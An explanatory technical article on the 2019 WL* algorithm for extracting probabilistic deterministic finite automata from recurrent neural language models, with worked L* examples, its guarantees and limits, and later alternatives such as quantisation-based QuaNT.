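# Extracting probabilistic automata from recurrent language models: the 2019 method of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav

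## Recurrent language models, finite automata and the L* algorithm

Automaton extraction means building a small state machine that behaves in nearly the same way as a trained neural network. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, presented at NeurIPS 2019, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav gave an algorithm that does this for language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token after any prefix of a sequence. The algorithm needs no access to the model's internals. It feeds sequences to the model, records the probabilities that come out, and uses them to build a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), a machine with finitely many states and one fixed next-token distribution in each.

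The 2019 method starts from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning ordinary yes/no automata. Most of the difficulty in the paper arises because L* relies on exact matches between answers, and a neural network's probabilities hardly ever match exactly.

### How a recurrent network produces probabilities

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, its state, from step to step. If $h_{t-1}$ is the state before token $x_t$, the network computes $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, with the same function $f$ at every step. In the simplest design, the Elman network, $f$ multiplies the old state by one matrix and the token's vector by another, adds the results and a constant, and applies a squashing function to each coordinate. The LSTM and the GRU, two variants widely used in 2019, have a more elaborate $f$ but also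 apply it at every step.

A second function turns the state into a distribution over next tokens. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, give the usual recipe: multiply the state by an output matrix to get one score per token, exponentiate the scores, and divide by their sum (the softmax). One of the "tokens" is a stop symbol, so the model also assigns a probability to every complete string $y = y_1 \dots y_n$:

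$$p(y) = p(\text{stop} \mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}).$$

An RNN language model is already a deterministic state machine, because the same prefix always leads to the same state and the same distribution. But it has no finite list of states, since the coordinates of a state are real numbers and a longer prefix can always produce a vector that no shorter prefix reached. For example, *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) showed that an LSTM can easily keep an unbounded count, which gives it a new state for each new total.

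On real hardware, an RNN has a finite number of states because computers store numbers with finite precision. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) therefore classes every deployed RNN language model as finite-state, with a number of states exponential in the size of the state vector. Even a vector of 100 coordinates that took only two values each would allow about $10^{30}$ states, too many to list.

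### DFAs, PDFAs and WFAs

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and token. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a string if reading it ends in one of them. For example, a DFA that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". Reading a 1 switches between them, reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and "even" is the accepting state.

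A PDFA keeps the states and transitions and replaces the accept/reject marks with numbers. Its weight function $\delta_W$ gives each state $q$ a probability for every token and for stopping, and in each state these sum to 1. Here is a PDFA with the same two states as the parity machine and some invented weights:

| State | P(0) | P(1) | P(stop) | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | even | odd |
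| odd | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | odd | even |

To get the probability of 110, follow the transitions and multiply: 0.2 for the first 1, 0.7 for the second, 0.7 for the 0, and 0.1 for stopping, which makes 0.0098. (One further condition: from every state there must be some route to a state that can stop. Otherwise the machine could run forever and the probabilities of finite strings would not add up to 1.)

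A weighted finite automaton (WFA) need not be in one particular state at a time, and the weights it assigns to strings need not be probabilities. It has an initial vector, a final vector and one matrix per token. The weight of a string is the initial vector times the matrices of its tokens in order, times the final vector. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example. The initial vector is (1, 2, 3). Reading b turns it into (−7, 19, 0), reading a turns that into (50, −14, 7), and multiplying by the final vector (0, −1, 1) gives the string ba a weight of 21.

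Other researchers had already extracted WFAs from RNNs by spectral learning, which factorises a matrix of string weights. Weiss and colleagues preferred PDFAs, first because a PDFA, like an RNN, is in one state at a time and gives one next-token distribution from each state. A person can also read through a list of its states, transitions and probabilities. Running a PDFA takes one table lookup per token, while a WFA needs a matrix multiplication. Finally, a PDFA always defines proper probabilities, whereas spectral learning can return a WFA that does not, even when the target does. This last reason is probably the weakest, because the paper mentions a known fix, which is to use a variant called quadratic weighted automata and normalise.

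Svete and Cotterell point out that some WFAs have no deterministic equivalent. Where one exists, it can be exponentially larger. Requiring determinism seems to lose little when the target is an RNN, since the network's own transitions are deterministic. Svete and Cotterell proved that Elman networks with a 0-or-1 step function in place of the squashing function represent exactly the same distributions as PDFAs, and *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) states the theorem for finite-precision RNNs. An exact PDFA therefore exists for such a network, but extraction depends on whether a small one approximates it closely.

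### L* on two small languages

L* learns a DFA for an unknown language from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed DFA is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA classifies wrongly. Angluin proved that neither kind alone is enough for a polynomial-time learner, as Fisman (2018) recounts in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*.

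L* can be explained with an infinite table that has a row and a column for every string. The entry in row $u$, column $v$ is 1 if the combined string $uv$ is in the language and 0 if not. If two prefixes have identical rows, the same continuations turn them into strings in the language, so a DFA can be in the same state after reading either one. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language that some DFA recognises has finitely many distinct rows, exactly as many as its smallest DFA has states. L* fills in a finite part of this table, called the observation table, and enlarges it until it has found every distinct row.

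Reid and Cao (2023), in *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton*, use the language of strings with an even number of 1s. The table starts with one row and one column, both for the empty string ε. That string has zero 1s, so the cell holds 1. L* then checks whether the table is closed, meaning that extending any row's prefix by one token leads to a row already in the table. Extending ε by 0 gives 1, which matches the existing row. Extending it by 1 gives 0, which matches no row, so L* adds a row for the prefix 1 and queries its extensions, 10 and 11.

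| Prefix | Column ε | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | state |
| 1 | 0 | state |
| 0 | 1 | extension, matches ε |
| 10 | 0 | extension, matches 1 |
| 11 | 1 | extension, matches ε |

The table is now closed. It must also be consistent, meaning that any two prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after both are extended by the same token. The two state rows differ, so the table is consistent. Each distinct row becomes a state and the extensions determine the transitions, which gives the two-state parity machine. The answer to the equivalence query is yes.

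This language is too easy to produce a counterexample. Niu (2019), in *Learning a DFA*, takes a slightly harder one, the strings in which the number of 0s is a multiple of three. The same steps again give two rows, but this time the proposed DFA is wrong: after the first 0 it rejects forever. The string 000 is a counterexample, since it belongs to the language and the proposal rejects it. L* adds 000 and all its prefixes as rows, and an inconsistency appears. The prefixes 0 and 00 both have the entry 0, yet one more 0 takes them to 00, which is outside the language, and 000, which is in it. The suffix 0 tells them apart, so it becomes a new column:

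| Prefix | Column ε | Column 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 000 | 1 | 0 |

The row for 000 repeats the row for ε. That leaves three distinct rows, hence three states, and the second proposal is correct.

Each repair to the table produces at least one new distinct row, and if the smallest correct DFA has $n$ states, there are only $n$ distinct rows to find. Reid and Cao use this to show that L* makes at most $n-1$ wrong proposals and runs in time polynomial in $n$ and the length of the longest counterexample.

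### The 2018 paper: a network in place of the target

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had already applied L* to trained RNNs in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017, presented at ICML 2018). Those RNNs were classifiers that accept or reject a string, so a membership query can be answered by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard, because comparing a DFA with a network exactly over all strings is probably intractable. Random sampling is the obvious substitute, but it is slow to find a counterexample when the two nearly agree.

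They solved this by dividing the network's space of state vectors into regions and treating each region as a state of a second, cruder automaton. The method explores outward from the network's initial vector, in parallel with the proposed DFA, and pairs each region with the DFA state that the same string reaches. If the network and the DFA classify a visited string differently, that string is a counterexample.

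The subtler case is when the exploration pairs one region with two different DFA states, reached by strings $w_1$ and $w_2$. L* proposes only minimal DFAs, so some suffix $s$ is accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other, and the procedure runs the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If the DFA and the network disagree on either string, that string is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the region contains vectors that behave differently, and a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin) splits it. The partition starts as a single region, and each split adds just one more, except for a more aggressive first split. Every counterexample from this procedure is genuine, but the procedure can miss errors, because the DFA and the crude automaton can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network.

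The check reads the network's state vectors, so it works only on recurrent networks. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars for nested structures. They replaced a check of this kind with random sampling so that their method would also run on transformers.

The 2018 method worked very well on networks that had learned simple languages. It recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of tiny benchmark languages, in under two seconds each. The team also trained 54 networks on random DFAs with 5 or 10 states, and the method recovered exactly the original DFA's language from 36 of them. A 1996 method, which divides each coordinate of the state into equal intervals in advance, had not finished after 1,000 seconds on comparable networks, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. On a GRU trained to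 recognise balanced parentheses, the extracted DFA reached a nesting depth of 8 within 400 seconds with the new equivalence check, but only 2 with random sampling.

Other networks had not learned the intended language. One LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but extraction quickly found that it wrongly accepted `25.net`. The extraction then failed. After 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and it got no further in the time allowed. Weiss and colleagues attribute this partly to L*'s intolerance to noise. L* has to reproduce each quirk of the network exactly, which adds states to the DFA.

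### Why unmodified L* fails on language models

A DFA only accepts or rejects each string, so it cannot represent the probabilities that a language model assigns. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a DFA that accepts every string with nonzero probability would accept all strings and need only one state. Accepting only tokens with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.1, would recover some structure, but it would treat probabilities of 0.11 and 0.95 the same.

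L* works with any finite set of labels, though, not just yes/no answers. Weiss and colleagues describe the natural adaptation, which is to label each prefix with its whole next-token distribution. This works for the two-state PDFA above. There are only two labels, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so L* would find the machine just as it found the parity DFA.

Suppose someone trains an RNN on strings from that PDFA and runs L* on the network instead. A well-trained network might give the token 0 a probability of 0.701 after the empty prefix, 0.698 after 0, and 0.6993 after 00. A person would see one state with some noise in its probabilities. Exact comparison treats the three values as different labels, and the next prefix may well add a fourth. Each time the closedness check fails, L* adds a row, and the check can fail again on that row's extensions. The table may never close, in which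 case L* never proposes an automaton. The polynomial bound doesn't help, because it is polynomial in the target's number of states, which for an RNN is either unbounded or extremely large.

So the 2019 paper sets a problem of approximation. Given an RNN language model $R$, find a PDFA $W$ such that after every prefix $p$ the next-token distributions of $W$ and $R$ have a low total variation distance. The paper defines this distance as the largest gap on any single token,

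$$\max_{\sigma}\,\bigl|P_W(\sigma \mid p) - P_R(\sigma \mid p)\bigr|,$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over the alphabet and the stop symbol. (Textbooks usually take half the sum of all the gaps, which can be much larger when there are many tokens.) To keep the number of states down, the algorithm ignores differences up to a fixed tolerance $t$ when it compares two rows of the table.

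## How the algorithm builds a probabilistic automaton

Weiss and colleagues call their algorithm WL*, short for weighted L*. It runs the same loop as L*, but the cells of the observation table hold probabilities, and rows match if they are close enough. Turning rows into states also takes much more work than in L*.

### Last-token probabilities

Each cell holds the probability of the last token of a string, given everything before it. To define this, let $P^p(w)$ be the total probability of all complete strings that begin with $w$. The last-token probability of $w\sigma$ is

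$$P^l(w\sigma)=\frac{P^p(w\sigma)}{P^p(w)}.$$

For the stop symbol, the numerator is the probability of $w$ as a complete string. An RNN makes the division unnecessary, because its softmax outputs the conditional probability of $\sigma$ given $w$ once the network has read $w$.

The cell in row $p$, column $s$ holds $P^l(ps)$. The table starts with one row, for the empty prefix ε, and one column for each token and the stop symbol, so every row contains at least the full next-token distribution after its prefix. The algorithm later adds columns for longer strings. In a column headed ba, for example, the entry is the probability of a after the prefix followed by b, regardless of how likely that b was.

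The algorithm compares last-token probabilities rather than whole-string probabilities, because the latter shrink towards zero as strings get longer, and all long strings would count as alike under a fixed tolerance. In the two-state PDFA above, both states stop with probability 0.1, so no complete string has a probability above 0.1, and with a tolerance of 0.1 every string would match every other. The last-token probability of the token 0 is still 0.7 in one state and 0.2 in the other, however long the prefix.

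### Comparing rows up to a tolerance

Two probabilities are t-equal if they differ by at most $t$, and two rows are t-equal if their entries are t-equal in every column. Unlike ordinary equality, this relation is not transitive. With $t = 0.1$, 0.5 is t-equal to 0.6 and 0.6 is t-equal to 0.7, but 0.5 and 0.7 differ by 0.2. L* can give identical rows the same state. In WL*, a row can be t-equal to two rows that are not t-equal to each other, and the algorithm must group it with only one of them.

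WL* expands the table until it is closed and consistent, as in L*, except that rows need only be t-equal and not identical.

WL* works through a queue of prefixes. If the next prefix has no row and is not t-equal to any existing row, WL* adds a row for it. If the prefix already has a row, WL* checks it for consistency against every row that is t-equal to it. When the check fails, some suffix separates the two prefixes, so WL* adds that suffix as a column and restarts the expansion. Otherwise, it adds the prefix's one-token extensions to the queue. An extension that is t-equal to an existing row does not get its own row, which leaves some transitions without a recorded destination.

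### Grouping rows into states

A valid grouping has to satisfy two constraints. The first is determinism: if two prefixes share a state, and the table has rows for both of them extended by the same token, those two rows must share a state as well. The other is that each state must be a clique, meaning that every pair of prefixes in it is t-equal. A separate state for each prefix would always satisfy both, so the hard part is keeping the number of states down. WL* does this in four steps:

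1. **Initial clustering.** DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, puts two rows together if a chain of rows connects them in steps of at most $t$. Rows with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in some column, and otherwise equal, end up in one cluster.
2. **Determinism.** If the same token leads from one cluster to several, WL* splits the cluster according to where the token leads.
3. **Cliques.** If a cluster's entries spread over more than $t$ in some column, WL* splits it along the column with the widest spread. A spread of $n$ times $t$ gives $n$ groups, rounded up.
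4. **Determinism again.** WL* repeats the determinism splits on the new clusters.

After the initial clustering, WL* only splits clusters. The early determinism splits are therefore unavoidable, because two prefixes that lead to different clusters will continue to do so. The clique splits involve some choice, so it makes sense to leave them until the forced splits are done. They may divide a cluster that was the shared destination of some transition, which can break determinism, so the determinism step has to run again. The clusters remain cliques after this step, since any part of a clique is itself a clique.

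Each cluster then becomes a state. If a transition has no recorded destination, WL* extends the most probable prefix in the cluster by the token and queries the row for the extended prefix. It directs the transition to a cluster that would still be a clique with this row added. If there is none, it uses a cluster containing at least one row t-equal to the new one, or otherwise any cluster. When several clusters qualify, the implementation picks one arbitrarily to save time.

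A state's probabilities are averages over the prefixes in its cluster $c$, weighted by how probable each prefix is:

$$\delta_W(c,\sigma)=\frac{\sum_{p\in c}P^p(p)\,P^l(p\sigma)}{\sum_{p\in c}P^p(p)}.$$

The imagined RNN gives the token 0 probabilities of 0.701 after ε, 0.698 after 0 and 0.6993 after 00. The prefixes themselves have probabilities 1, 0.701 and about 0.489. If they form one state, its probability for 0 is the average of the three values weighted by the prefix probabilities, about 0.6997.

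### A worked extraction

Weiss and colleagues work through a complete run with tolerance $t = 0.1$. The target is a known PDFA over the tokens a and b, so the answers contain no noise, but the tolerance still causes problems.

The row for ε is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for a, b and stop. After the prefix a, the distribution is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), which is 0.2 away on the token a, so a becomes a row:

| Prefix | a | b | stop |
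|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The remaining extensions, b, aa and ab, all have the same distribution as ε. The table is closed, and the first hypothesis has two states. Reading a in the ε state leads to the a state, and every other transition leads to the ε state.

On a run of a's this automaton alternates between its states, so after aaa it gives the next a a probability of 0.7. The target gives 0.5, which makes aaa a counterexample. WL* adds all of its prefixes as rows, which here means aa and aaa. The rows for ε and aa are now identical, yet one more a takes them to a, where the next a has probability 0.7, and to aaa, where it has 0.5. The suffix aa separates them and becomes a column. (Every row in this example starts with one of the two distributions above, so the next tables write $D_1$ for the one after ε and $D_2$ for the one after a.)

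| Prefix | a, b, stop | aa |
|---|---|---|
| ε | $D_1$ | 0.7 |
| a | $D_2$ | 0.5 |
| aa | $D_1$ | 0.5 |
| aaa | $D_1$ | 0.6 |

The new column has the values 0.7 for ε, 0.5 for aa and 0.6 for aaa. DBSCAN puts all three prefixes in one cluster, linked through aaa, and leaves a on its own. This clustering is not deterministic, because the token a leads from ε to the other cluster but from aa to aaa, which is in the same cluster. WL* therefore separates ε from aa. The prefix aaa could join either one, because it is equally close to both and its extension aaaa has no row. It is placed with aa, so the second hypothesis has three states: {ε}, {a} and {aa, aaa}.

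Sampling soon produces the counterexample bb. The target's distribution there is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), and the hypothesis gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). WL* adds rows for b and bb. The row for b is identical to the row for aa, but after one more b the target gives a a probability of 0.7 in one case and 0.5 in the other. The separating suffix is ba:

| Prefix | a, b, stop | aa | ba |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | $D_1$ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
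| a | $D_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aa | $D_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aaa | $D_1$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | $D_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| bb | $D_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

DBSCAN now returns {ε, aa, aaa, b} and {a, bb}. The determinism step splits off ε as before. It can't separate b from aa, because the table has a row for bb but none for aab, so it can't compare their destinations. The clique step does separate them, because their values in the ba column, 0.5 for aa and 0.7 for b, differ by twice the tolerance. It splits the cluster into {aa, aaa} and {b}.

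The third hypothesis has four states: {ε}, {a, bb}, {aa, aaa} and {b}. Five of its eight transitions come from rows of the table, and WL* fills in the other three by best match. Sampling finds no counterexample, and none exists, although the automaton is not an exact copy of the target. The table implies that the target has at least six states. Three of them have distributions within 0.1 of one another, and the extracted automaton merges these into one.

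The row for aaa is also t-equal to the row for b, so grouping the rows as {aa} and {aaa, b} would have met the same constraints. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, consider it an important drawback of the tolerance that the result can depend on arbitrary grouping choices. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA*, had avoided the clustering step by sorting probabilities into fixed intervals.

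### Searching for counterexamples

In the example, the counterexamples aaa and bb came from random sampling. WL* samples up to 500 strings from the target's distribution and up to 500 from the hypothesis's. It compares the two models' next-token distributions at every prefix of every string. The first prefix where these distributions are not t-equal is the counterexample, and if there is none, WL* accepts the automaton.

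This is crude and can easily miss errors on rare prefixes. If both models generate a prefix once in 10,000 strings, 1,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including it. Such an error matters little for typical text but could matter a lot to someone looking for unusual behaviour. A fixed sample size also makes it hard to say how reliable an acceptance is. Da Silva and Yovine instead draw a larger sample at each successive query, which bounds the chance of ever accepting an automaton that errs on more than a chosen fraction of inputs.

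Okudono and colleagues, who extract WFAs, use the RNN's state vectors to search more deliberately. Their search is a weighted version of the 2018 equivalence check. Like the RNN, a WFA updates a vector at each step, so they fit a regression that predicts the WFA's vector from the RNN's. If the predictions for two strings are close, the strings probably lead to similar behaviour, so there is little point in exploring beyond both.

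The search keeps a queue of candidate strings, initially containing only ε. It takes the candidate with the highest priority and compares the outputs of the RNN and the WFA on it. If they differ by at least a set amount (0.05 in the experiments), the candidate is a counterexample. If not, the search refits the regression where necessary and counts the earlier candidates whose predictions lie nearby. If there are at most $M$, it adds the candidate's one-token extensions to the queue, giving them higher priority the further the candidate lies from anything already tested. Otherwise, it drops that branch.

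The search accepts the WFA when the queue is empty. Because the queue may never empty, the search also accepts once the top candidate is longer than any string the RNN could have seen in training, a limit of 20 tokens in the experiments.

Okudono and colleagues compared this guided search with a breadth-first search on RNNs trained to imitate random WFAs. When the training strings covered every pattern evenly, breadth-first search with the largest budget was slightly more accurate than the best guided search, with a mean squared error of 0.00042 against 0.00044, and took about as long. The guided search did best when the training data left out certain patterns, and in that case the lowest setting, $M = 2$, worked best. Their explanation is that an RNN behaves unpredictably on patterns missing from its training data, and a low $M$ keeps the search from following that behaviour.

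It is hard to tell from this whether guided search would improve WL*, because the search was not compared with random sampling. Sampling from the network may already have some of the same advantage, since a well-trained network seldom generates strings unlike its training data. Weiss and colleagues call the guided search more sophisticated but found sampling effective enough in practice.

### Early stopping, thresholds and the choice of t

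On a large target the loop may take too long to finish, so WL* can stop at any time and build an automaton from the table it has. In the experiments, Weiss and colleagues capped the table at 5,000 prefixes and 100 suffixes. After reaching the suffix limit, WL* keeps adding rows but stops checking consistency. When it reaches the prefix limit or the time limit, it groups the existing rows into states and accepts the result without another equivalence query.

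Because the table may stay unfinished, WL* takes prefixes from the queue in order of probability, so that its rows cover the strings the network is most likely to produce. When several suffixes would separate a prefix from rows that match it, WL* compares each suffix's probability after the two prefixes and uses the lower value as the suffix's score. It then adds the suffix with the highest score as a column.

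Very unlikely tokens need separate treatment. Because of the softmax, even a token that never appeared in training gets a small probability. Reading that token puts the network into states that training never shaped, and these can be numerous and meaningless. Weiss and colleagues imagine adding a third token, c, to the example above. This token has a tiny probability in every state and leads to an enormous second automaton. Learning that automaton would take a long time and hardly improve the approximation.

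WL* avoids this with two thresholds. A new prefix gets a row only if its last token has a probability of at least $\varepsilon_P$, and a new suffix gets a column only if its probability after each of the two prefixes it separates is at least $\varepsilon_S$. Both thresholds were 0.01 in most runs on the harder test languages. The networks in the paper had at most 60 tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, at least 9,900 of the one-word extensions of any prefix would fall below the threshold, because at most 100 words can each have a probability of 0.01 or more.

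Weiss and colleagues first set the tolerance $t$ to one divided by the number of tokens, because each token would have that probability if all were equally likely. This rule works badly for small alphabets. With two tokens it gives $t = 0.5$, which is just enough to merge the two states of the parity PDFA, whose probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 differ by 0.5. They later found that $t = 0.1$ often separates states well, even with larger alphabets.

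The exception was a 20-token language from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. With $t = 0.1$, WL* quickly accepted a single-state automaton. With $t = 0.05$ and both thresholds at zero, it built one with 152 states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav advise starting with a large tolerance and lowering it if WL* accepts an automaton too quickly.

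## What the tolerance guarantees, and later alternatives to it

Weiss and colleagues prove that WL* returns a proper PDFA that matches the network to within the tolerance $t$ on a known set of sequences, which grows as the algorithm runs. Agreement on all other sequences depends on the equivalence query, which only checks sampled strings. If the run ends at a size or time limit, the PDFA has not passed this check, but the proven guarantees still hold.

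### Guarantees for the prefixes in the table

The output is a PDFA because of the way WL* builds it. After the last determinism step, a token leads from each cluster to at most one cluster, and the best-match rule fills in the missing transitions. Every state therefore has exactly one successor per token. Its probabilities are a weighted average of distributions that each sum to 1, so they sum to 1 as well. (Every state can also stop, because an RNN's softmax always gives the stop symbol some probability.)

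Two models are t-consistent on a sequence if their next-token probabilities are t-equal at every step of it. Weiss and colleagues prove that the automaton and the network are t-consistent on every sequence made of a prefix $p$ in the table plus one more token or the stop symbol. The proof has three steps:

1. If the table has a row for $p$, it has a row for every shorter prefix of $p$. WL* only ever adds one-token extensions of existing rows, or a counterexample together with all its prefixes.
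2. When the automaton reads $p$, it ends in the cluster that contains $p$. This holds for the empty prefix, which defines the initial state. If it holds for one prefix, it holds for any one-token extension that has a row, because WL* takes the transition from that row.
3. The cluster is a clique, so all its members give the next token a probability within $t$ of the one after $p$. The average of these values is within $t$ of it too.

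A counterexample therefore always adds at least one row, because the two models already agree to within $t$ after every prefix that has a row. A failed closedness check also adds a row. A failed consistency check adds only a column, but that column permanently separates two rows that were previously $t$-equal. A table with $n$ rows has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of rows, so WL* can add only finitely many columns this way before it adds another row or proposes an automaton.

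If rows were compared exactly, the number of columns would grow at most linearly with the number of rows. Under a tolerance, a new column can separate two rows and leave both t-equal to a third, so the bound is quadratic. For 5,000 rows, the bound is about 12.5 million columns, far more than the 100 suffixes allowed in the experiments.

None of this proves that the loop ends. The set of guaranteed sequences grows as the algorithm runs, but a new row can change the grouping, and the automaton may then get worse on sequences outside the table. Weiss and colleagues' conclusion that the model improves for as long as the algorithm runs is therefore a little strong. The table can leave out many sequences, even short ones. With 20 tokens there are 8,000 strings of length three, more than a table of 5,000 prefixes can hold.

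### Agreement on all other sequences

A perfect equivalence query would extend the guarantee to every sequence, because it would accept only an automaton that is t-consistent with the network on all of them. WL* checks only sampled sequences, so Weiss and colleagues claim a "probable guarantee", which they do not quantify.

If a fraction $q$ of the strings the network generates contain a counterexample, the chance that 500 independent samples include none of these strings is $(1-q)^{500}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.006. So finding no counterexample in 500 samples shows, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of the network's strings contain one. Another 500 samples from the automaton, also without a counterexample, give the same bound for the strings it generates.

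This bound applies to a single query, but WL* runs new queries until an automaton passes. Over three queries, the chance of accepting an automaton that breaks the 0.6% limit could be as high as 15%. Keeping that chance at 5% across all three would raise the limit to about 0.8%. The bound also limits the share of strings with a counterexample but not the size of the error, so a probability in such a string could be off by 0.11 or by 0.9.

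### How much a tolerance of 0.1 allows

Even an automaton that is t-consistent with the network on every sequence can be a poor model of it. The calculations below illustrate this with invented numbers and $t = 0.1$.

Errors compound over a sequence. Suppose the network gives the next token a probability of 0.5 at each of 20 steps, and the automaton gives it 0.6. Every step is within the tolerance, but the automaton's probability for the whole sequence is too high by a factor of

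$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{20} \approx 38.$$

Averaging helps a little, because within a state, overestimates for some of the table's prefixes balance underestimates for others. But the probabilities along a particular sequence may all be overestimates.

Because the tolerance is absolute, it allows larger relative errors for unlikely tokens. At a tolerance of 0.1, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11 are t-equal, though they differ by a factor of 11. Three such errors in a row can put the probability of a sequence off by a factor of more than 1,300. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for predicting the next token than for estimating how likely a long sequence is.

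The distance measure also matters, because a limit on the largest single difference still allows many small ones. For example, a distribution uniform over the first ten of 20 tokens and one uniform over the last ten differ by 0.1 on every token, so they are t-equal at t = 0.1 even though they have no token in common. Their total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 1, the maximum. If the network produces these distributions after two equally likely prefixes, and the other columns don't separate the prefixes, WL* can merge them into a state that gives all 20 tokens a probability of 0.05.

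This problem does not arise with two tokens and a stop symbol. The three differences sum to zero, so the largest equals the other two combined in absolute value, and both measures give the same number. The problem grows with the alphabet, which supports the original rule of setting $t$ to one divided by the number of tokens. That rule would give 0.05 here and keep the two distributions separate. The problem may also partly explain why $t = 0.1$ produced a single state on the 20-token SPiCe language.

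### Fixed intervals in place of a tolerance

A tolerance can leave the choice of which states to group arbitrary, and that choice can change the size of the automaton. Carrasco and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the token a has probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a tolerance of 0.15. The 0.5 state can be grouped with either of the others. Grouping it with the 0.6 state reduces the automaton to two states, but grouping it with the 0.4 state still leaves three, because the token a then leads from the two grouped states to different groups, and they must be separated again to keep the automaton deterministic.

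Weiss and colleagues had considered a transitive alternative, quantisation, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into fixed intervals and treats two probabilities as equal if they fall in the same one. They set it aside in a footnote because it may be too aggressive at the edges of the intervals. For example, with ten equal intervals, the imagined RNN from the first section has a value of 0.701 just above the edge at 0.7 and values of 0.698 and 0.6993 just below it. The learner would have to treat 0.701 as different from the other two, even though it would treat 0.61 and 0.69 as equal.

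Mayr and colleagues used quantisation anyway in their 2022 algorithm, QuaNT. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into $\kappa$ equal intervals ensures that two probabilities in the same interval differ by at most $1/\kappa$, so quantisation also keeps errors within a tolerance. Since each distribution belongs to exactly one combination of intervals, QuaNT needs no clustering.

QuaNT also replaces the observation table with a tree. Each leaf is a state, represented by one prefix that reaches it, and each inner node holds a suffix. To find the state for a new prefix, QuaNT starts at the root and appends the suffix there to the prefix. It queries the target for the next-token distribution after the combined string and follows the branch whose intervals match that distribution, repeating until it reaches a leaf. If no branch matches, the prefix becomes a new state. A lookup needs at most one query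 per level of the tree, whereas a table needs an entry for every column.

On random PDFAs with two tokens and around 300 states, QuaNT ran roughly 60 times faster than Mayr and colleagues' own variant of WL*, a learner that uses a table and a tolerance. The variant replaces DBSCAN with a simple greedy method and checks equivalence exactly, which is possible when the target is a known PDFA. QuaNT also handled targets with a nominal size of 5,000 states, for which Mayr and colleagues estimate that the variant would need almost a month. QuaNT was slower in only one setting, where about 300 states shared just two distributions.

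It's hard to conclude much from these experiments about tolerances and intervals, because both learners scored perfectly on every accuracy measure. The targets had no noise, and with 1,000 intervals against a tolerance of 0.001, there was very little approximation to do. A test of the edge problem would need a noisy target, such as a trained network. QuaNT differs from the variant in its comparison rule and its data structure, so the experiments don't show how much of the speed-up comes from each.

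### A model with no finite grouping

*A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to any equivalence relation between distributions. For example, two distributions can count as equivalent if they have the same most likely tokens. The team tested this version on LSTM and transformer language models.

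In theoretical work from December 2024, Carrasco and colleagues call two prefixes congruent if, after every possible continuation, their next-token distributions are equivalent under a chosen relation. This extends the Myhill–Nerode idea behind L* from yes/no answers to distributions. If the prefixes fall into finitely many classes, the learner terminates and returns an automaton with the fewest possible states. The number of classes is finite exactly when some PDFA matches the language model under that relation.

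That last statement is false for a tolerance. A counterexample is a language model with a single token, $a$, and a list of numbers with ever-growing gaps, such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11. After $n$ copies of $a$, the model gives a probability of 0.4 to another $a$ if $n$ is on the list and 0.6 if it isn't. With $t = 0.15$, a one-state PDFA that always gives 0.5 is within the tolerance at every step.

However, the prefixes cannot be grouped into finitely many cliques. Take the prefixes with 2 and 4 copies of a. Both lengths are on the list, so the next a has a probability of 0.4 after each. After two more copies of a, the lengths are 4, which is on the list, and 6, which is not, so the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, which differ by more than the tolerance. The same happens with any two lengths on the list, because the gaps that follow them differ. Each of the infinitely many prefixes whose lengths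 are on the list therefore needs its own clique.

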